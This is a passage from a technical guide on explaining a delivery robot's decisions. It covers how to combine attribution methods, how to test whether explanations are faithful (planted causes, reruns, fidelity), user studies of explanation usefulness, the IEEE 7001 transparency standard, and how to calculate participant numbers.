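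Decker and colleagues prove that the infidelity of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the methods' infidelities, minus a term that grows as the methods differ more. Averaging is therefore never worse than the average method, but it can be worse than the best one. Their results for five image classifiers show both effects (lower is better):

| Classifier | Best single method | Plain average | Less weight where methods disagree | Optimised weights |
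|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.675 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.945 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.447 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.335 |

Plain averaging did worse than the best single method every time, though an engineer may not know in advance which method that is. Optimised weights improved on it by 7% to 13%. This is partly because the program optimised the same measure that the table reports, but the combined scores also did best on related measures it had not optimised. The best weights varied widely from image to image, which suggests that no fixed choice of method would do as well. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the methods would remain after combining them, and they leave combinations with counterfactuals to future work.

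The type of average also affects the result. *WISCA* (2025) compared ways of forming a consensus, using datasets where the researchers knew which inputs should rank highest. On the two binary-classification datasets, voting and the paper's own method always found these inputs, while geometric and harmonic means did very poorly, probably because a single score near zero pulls these means towards zero, however high the other scores are.

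None of this helps if the scores are answers to different questions. Averaging the delivery robot's two sets of margin scores in Case A gives −0.155 for the battery and −0.125 for the distance. Because the margin is a simple sum, these are exactly the scores for a baseline halfway between the two trips, with 47.5% charge and 15 metres to go. The explanation would therefore compare Case A with a trip that the robot never made and that no one asked about.

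Mixing methods can be worse. In the earlier LIME example for Case A, 0.10 more charge raised the output by 0.25 and 20 more metres lowered it by 0.25. The Shapley scores were −1/2 for both inputs. Averaging these numbers gives −0.125 for the battery and −0.375 for the distance, so the distance appears three times as important, although each method gave the two inputs scores of equal size. This happens because LIME's signs describe the effect of increasing an input, while Shapley signs describe the effect of its actual value. Decker and colleagues avoid this error by using scores normalised to lie between 0 and 1.

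Averaging over baselines makes sense when they all come from one stated group. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that averaging the Shapley scores for each baseline in a dataset gives the Shapley score for the dataset as a whole. An engineer could therefore average over the last 100 deliveries and have the robot say, "Compared with my last 100 trips, my low battery reduced my margin most."

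### Four ways to present the result

The simplest option is to pick one explanation, which keeps the answer short. Love and colleagues' results on the home-assistance robot support this option, because merging explanations often added false statements to a correct cause. For the person in the corridor in Case B, the counterfactual would be the best choice because it covers both the door and the charge.

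An engineer can also list the answers, each labelled with its question: "What stopped me: the closed door. What would have changed my decision: an open door, together with more charge or a shorter trip. What contributed most, compared with an average trip: the door." This keeps all the information and suits an investigator, but the reader has to work out how the parts fit together. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) gave people one explanation based on a claim's content and another based on its social context. When the two conflicted, most participants relied on one, and a few felt stuck.

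An LLM can do this work for the reader by summarising the answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that Martens and colleagues found general users considered LLM-written narratives more convincing than the bare output in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. Narratives based on SHAP also tended to greatly improve users' understanding of the model's reasoning, which is a better reason to use them than persuasiveness.

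It is safer to build the joined text by the working rule and let the LLM improve only the wording than to let it choose which claims to keep. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes a program that splits a set of explanations into single claims and keeps those that more than half of the explanations support. This is reasonable for repeated runs of one method, where a rare claim is more likely to be noise. But in Case B, a vote among the three techniques would keep "the door was closed" and drop "opening it wouldn't have been enough", because only the counterfactual contains that second claim.

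If a real contradiction remains, the robot should report it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a majority vote or an LLM judge can produce an answer without showing which evidence supports it, and that disagreement does not always mean there is an error. Suppose the delivery robot's rule received "door closed" but a saved camera image shows an open door. The robot could say, "I turned back because my camera software reported a closed door, but the image from that moment seems to show it open." A technician would know to check the camera software, whereas a vote between the two records could hide the fault.

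## Testing whether the explanations are true and useful

Explanations can agree with one another and still be wrong, so they need to be tested against the agent. Checks that need no participants should come first, because they take little effort and there is little point in asking people to use false explanations.

### Planting a known cause

On the average trip, with 60% of its charge, 20 metres to go and an open door, the delivery robot goes on. An engineer can change something so that it returns, ask why, and see whether the answer names the change:

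| What the engineer does | What a correct answer names | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the door | The door | Naming the battery as well |
| Closes the door and lowers the charge to 20% | Both | A template names only the door |
| Lowers the charge to 20% and fills the corridor with people | The charge | An LLM blames the crowd |
| Makes the camera report an open door as closed | The camera's reading | The rule's explainer reports a closed door |
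| Adds a bug that sends the robot back on every fifth trip | The bug, or no reason at all | An LLM invents a reason |

An explainer that listed every input would nearly always include the cause, so the engineer also has to record whether the answer contains anything false, as Love and colleagues did for HEXAR. The row with two causes matters because a search that tries each change on its own is almost guaranteed to find a single planted cause.

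The engineer can only plant causes he or she has thought of, and these will probably be ones the explainer already covers. So a colleague who did not build the explainer should choose at least some of the causes to plant.

### Changing the cause that the explanation names

In the next check, a program takes a real decision and its explanation, changes whatever the explanation names, and reruns the policy. Nobody has to know the true cause in advance, so the program can check thousands of logged decisions.

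This rerun would be an unfair test of a feature ranking that shows only how much each feature contributed. In Case B, the door's Shapley score of −2/3 is correct even though the robot would still have returned if the door had been open. A fair test would recompute the scores and confirm that they add up to the difference from the baseline. But if an LLM turns the score into a claim about what would have happened with the door open, the rerun is the right test.

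The right test for an explanation can depend on its wording. "Compared with an average trip, the closed door contributed most to my return" can be checked against the recomputed average alone. If an LLM rewrites this as "I would have gone on if the door had been open", the right test is to rerun the agent with the door open, and the new sentence fails that test.

| Technique | Suitable check |
|---|---|
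| Template | Compare the reason with the branch that ran |
| Feature importance | Recompute the contributions for the stated baseline and output |
| Counterfactual about the circumstances | Make the change and rerun the policy |
| Forecast for another action | Compare earlier forecasts with real trips |
| Surrogate model | Compare its decisions with the agent's in new situations |
| LLM that words a known reason | Extract the facts from the text and compare them with the input |
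| LLM that finds the reason | Plant causes, then change the cause that it names |

The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of situations in which it picks the same action as the agent. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) measured fidelity over about 2,000 steps for CAPS, a program that summarises a learned policy as a graph. Each node is a group of similar situations described in words, and each arrow is an action.

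*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test on causal models of learning agents. An engineer draws the causal links, and a program learns the equations while the agent trains. The models predicted the agent's action more than 90% of the time in the strategy game StarCraft II, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose movements vary continuously. Explanations from a model that predicts the robot this poorly are unlikely to help a person predict it.

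A surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still be useless for explaining a rare action. If the delivery robot returned on 5% of its trips, a surrogate that always predicted "go on" would have a fidelity of 95% but could not explain any of the returns. An engineer should therefore calculate fidelity separately for each action.

### False statements, rewording and time

A tester counts false statements by splitting each explanation into single claims and comparing each claim with the log, the code or a rerun. For example, "I turned back at 14:03 because the door was closed and my battery was low" contains claims about a time, two readings and two causes, and any one of them could be wrong even if the rest are right.

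Finding no false statements in a small sample of answers is weak evidence that an explainer is accurate. If 5% of its answers contained a false statement, a random sample of 59 would still contain no false statements about once in 20 tries, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5% therefore needs at least 59 answers without a false statement, and they should come from different situations.

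The tester then rephrases the question. "Why did you turn back?", "What made you return?" and "Why are you leaving with my parcel?" should all produce the same cause and numbers, although the wording may differ. An LLM's answers can also vary when the question stays the same, so it helps to ask one version several times. If the rephrasing introduces a new foil, such as waiting by the door, the answer may have to change. Consistency isn't evidence of truth, because a template with an outdated threshold will give the same wrong answer every time.

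Finally, the tester measures the time from the question to the reply, including the time the selector takes. The robot should be driving during this test, because its computer then has less spare capacity. An average can hide long waits, so the tester should report the slowest 5% of replies separately.

### What to ask people to do

A true explanation may still be useless to the person who hears it. Studies of explanations often ask participants only for their opinions. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that researchers should also measure actionability, the ability of an explanation to change what people do. For the delivery robot, participants could have four tasks:

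- Predict its next action. In Case B, what will it do if someone opens the door?
- Find a fault. Is the problem in the camera, the battery or the rule?
- Fix the fault. What should someone do so that the parcel arrives?
- Decide whether to accept a decision, when some of the decisions are wrong.

The last task measures calibrated trust, which means relying on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose that without explanations, participants accept 80% of its right decisions and 40% of its wrong ones, and that with explanations, they accept 90% and 70%. Their trust has increased, but they have become worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

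Winikoff's study of pancake-making and rescue robots shows that a trust score alone is not very informative. For both robots, trust was half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, participants who received a full explanation were less confident that the robot had done the right thing than those who received none. Winikoff treats both robots as trustworthy, so the extra trust was welcome, but the study could not show whether the same explanations would also increase trust in a robot that was making mistakes.

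### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues tested prediction with 120 people, who watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Participants could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. A typical answer was that it built supply depots, rather than barracks, because it wanted more depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, with 2 points for a right answer and 1 for "I don't know":

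| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal model | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal model | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action would probably increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so participants without explanations had learned very little from the clips. When Madumal and colleagues stopped giving points for "I don't know", the averages hardly changed. The best group then got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, and the group with no explanation got 4.2. The simpler causal explanations were significantly better than both the list of variables and no explanation, but the more detailed ones were not.

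The CAPS study found a much larger effect. Its 163 responses concerned Mountain Car, a game in which a car has to climb a hill. Participants saw one image from the game, found the matching node in a graph and predicted the agent's next action. Two of the graphs came from older methods and had no descriptions in words:

| Graph | Right node | Right action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not asked | 3% | not asked |
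| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The 3% is far worse than guessing among the game's three actions. The car is too weak to drive straight up the hill and often has to move away from the goal to gain speed, so people who relied on common sense predicted the wrong action. Explanations can help most in such a game, and the difference would probably be smaller for an agent that behaves as people expect.

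Participants also learned the right node before they predicted the action, which made the second question easier. The study used only three images, which the researchers had picked. I therefore consider it good evidence that labelled graphs help people more than unlabelled ones, but weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

A robot that has stopped in the kitchen needs someone to get it going again. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which explanations help people do this. Their simulated robot had to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and it failed for one of six reasons. Participants identified the cause and suggested a solution, first for six failures without explanations and then for twelve more. Different groups received different amounts of information about the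 later failures:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed action | "Robot could not find the object." |
| Failed action and its context | "... because the object is hidden from view." |
| Last successful action and failed action | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object |
| All three | It finished scanning but could not find the object, which is hidden from view |

A fifth group received no explanations. Among the 70 people analyzed, those whose explanations included the context improved more at identifying causes and finding solutions than those who received no explanation. They also improved more at identifying causes than those whose explanations covered only actions. Including the last successful action also helped, and explanations with both the context and that action worked best.

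The result for solutions is more convincing. "The object is hidden from view" nearly states the cause, so a participant could identify it just by reading the sentence, but would still have to work out what to do about it. However, the evidence for solutions was statistically weaker, and each group had only 13 to 15 people.

Das and colleagues then trained ten versions of a neural network to write the most complete kind of explanation. The versions produced exactly the right sentence 82% of the time on average, and the researchers tested the best one with 41 people in a simulated office. People who saw its explanations identified causes significantly better than people who saw none, and did not differ significantly from people who saw hand-written ones. With 12 to 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

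Naming the objects involved helps further. In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, Das and Chernova (2021) had a program extract the positions and properties of objects from the robot's camera image. It could then explain that the credit card was underneath a newspaper, instead of saying "the credit card is occluded". The program ranked the relations between objects by relevance to the failure, because this fact would have been hard to find in a list of everything near the card. In a study with 90 people, the new explanations significantly improved both fault finding and assistance compared with the earlier ones.

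*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether explanations helped 70 people work out why a simulated robot had gone wrong while making coffee from strange ingredients. The researchers moved, blocked or removed an object, and participants had to identify the object and the change from 16 possible combinations. Everyone saw a video and four images of the robot. One group also saw images of what the robot would have expected its surroundings to look like if it had chosen the correct action. That group was right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others, and took no longer. Explanations in words might not work as well as these images did.

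The group with explanations also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. But the robot had failed or worked inefficiently in every scenario, so the extra trust is hard to count as a success unless participants were rating the explanations rather than the robot.

### The Georgia Tech comparison

These studies compare a few closely related explanations. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation against giving none. At Georgia Tech's request, 286 people took part through an online work platform. They answered questions about short stories, such as what a character would prefer, with advice from a virtual agent that was wrong on five of the fourteen main questions.

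The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and when the advice was wrong, the explanation still supported it. The study therefore compares ways of presenting a reason and cannot show which technique finds the correct reason. The agent also gave advice rather than acting on its own as a robot does.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference on the objective measures. Accuracy, speed and how often people accepted the agent's advice were similar across groups, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Each group had only about 36 people, so small benefits may have gone undetected.

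The subjective ratings did differ. Participants rated the explanations on 30 statements, such as whether they could follow the agent's reasoning, and rated their trust separately:

| Explanation | Explainability rating | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature-importance scores | 167 | 61.8 |
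| Share of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

Only counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation, and probabilities scored significantly lower than every other kind of explanation. The differences in trust were not significant. Explainability ratings correlated at 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with accuracy. People who found the agent easier to understand therefore tended to trust it more, but were only slightly more likely to answer correctly.

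### Explanations that people like but cannot use

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked participants to choose the best age to claim US Social Security, the state pension. Some received useful explanations, some received explanations with no useful content, and some received none. Participants found the empty explanations just as satisfying as the useful ones, but those with useful explanations did significantly better on objective measures of understanding than the other two groups.

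Explanations can also make people overconfident. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked participants to work out what goal a learning agent was pursuing, and found that the explanations it tested led them to overestimate how well they could do this. In a second CAPS study, 31 of 51 students started with the highest level of confidence in their understanding of a simple grid game. Only 55% of them correctly predicted how many steps the agent would take, while all nine students who started at the second-lowest level did. Liu and colleagues suspect that the confident students did not consult the graph.

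Researchers still rely on participants' ratings. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated one kind of causal explanation an average of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for reliability. These ratings are encouraging, but participants might have rated empty explanations highly too.

Ratings remain useful for finding sentences that are rude, confusing or too long, since the listener is the best judge of that. They are a poor basis for choosing a technique or claiming that users understand the robot. A study that collects ratings should at least include a group that receives empty explanations. The delivery robot could tell this group, "I returned because my program selected the return action." If people rate that as highly as the real explanation, the ratings are not evidence that the real one taught them anything.

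### IEEE 7001 as an acceptance list

The transparency standard that Winfield and colleagues described as a draft has since been published as IEEE 7001. According to IEEE, the engineering association that issued it, people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. The standard sets testable levels of transparency but includes no advice for designers on how to reach them.

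Besides the "why did you just do that?" function at level 3, the draft's levels for users include a "what would you do if … ?" function at level 4. The test for each level is only whether the required property is demonstrably present. A company can turn the levels into a stricter acceptance list by adding a test of the answers:

| Requirement in the draft | Additional test |
|---|---|
| "Why did you just do that?" | Plant causes, and change the causes that the robot names |
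| "What would you do if … ?" | Create the situation and see whether the robot does what it predicted |
| A log of decisions and the reasons for them, for investigators | Have someone reconstruct ten decisions from the log alone |

The second question needs some cases that the robot has no input for. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a person asking a care robot what it would do if they fell down. The delivery robot cannot detect a fall, so its correct answer would be, "I wouldn't notice. I would go on if the door was open and I had enough charge."

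The acceptance list should require both functions explicitly, because the draft's user levels are not cumulative, so a robot can meet level 4 without meeting level 3. A general statement of compliance means little, since a user manual alone can be enough to comply. The draft also left level 5 for users undefined, whereas IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* mentions five levels for every group. Anyone who needs formal compliance should therefore work from the published text.

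### How many participants to recruit

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether counterfactuals help people predict the delivery robot's next action better than templates do. Each participant sees one kind of explanation and makes one prediction. If p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of correct predictions, each group needs about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. With 60% for templates and 75% for counterfactuals,

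n = 7.84 · (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149.

The number of participants needed depends heavily on the expected difference between groups. Eighteen people per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the CAPS study (47% against 87%), but detecting a difference as small as 71% against 76% would take about 1,218 per group.

Asking each person ten questions reduces the number of people needed by less than a factor of ten, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.2, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The engineer then needs 418 answers per group, or 42 people. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5 and each group needs 82 people, so a small pilot study to estimate the correlation first is worthwhile.
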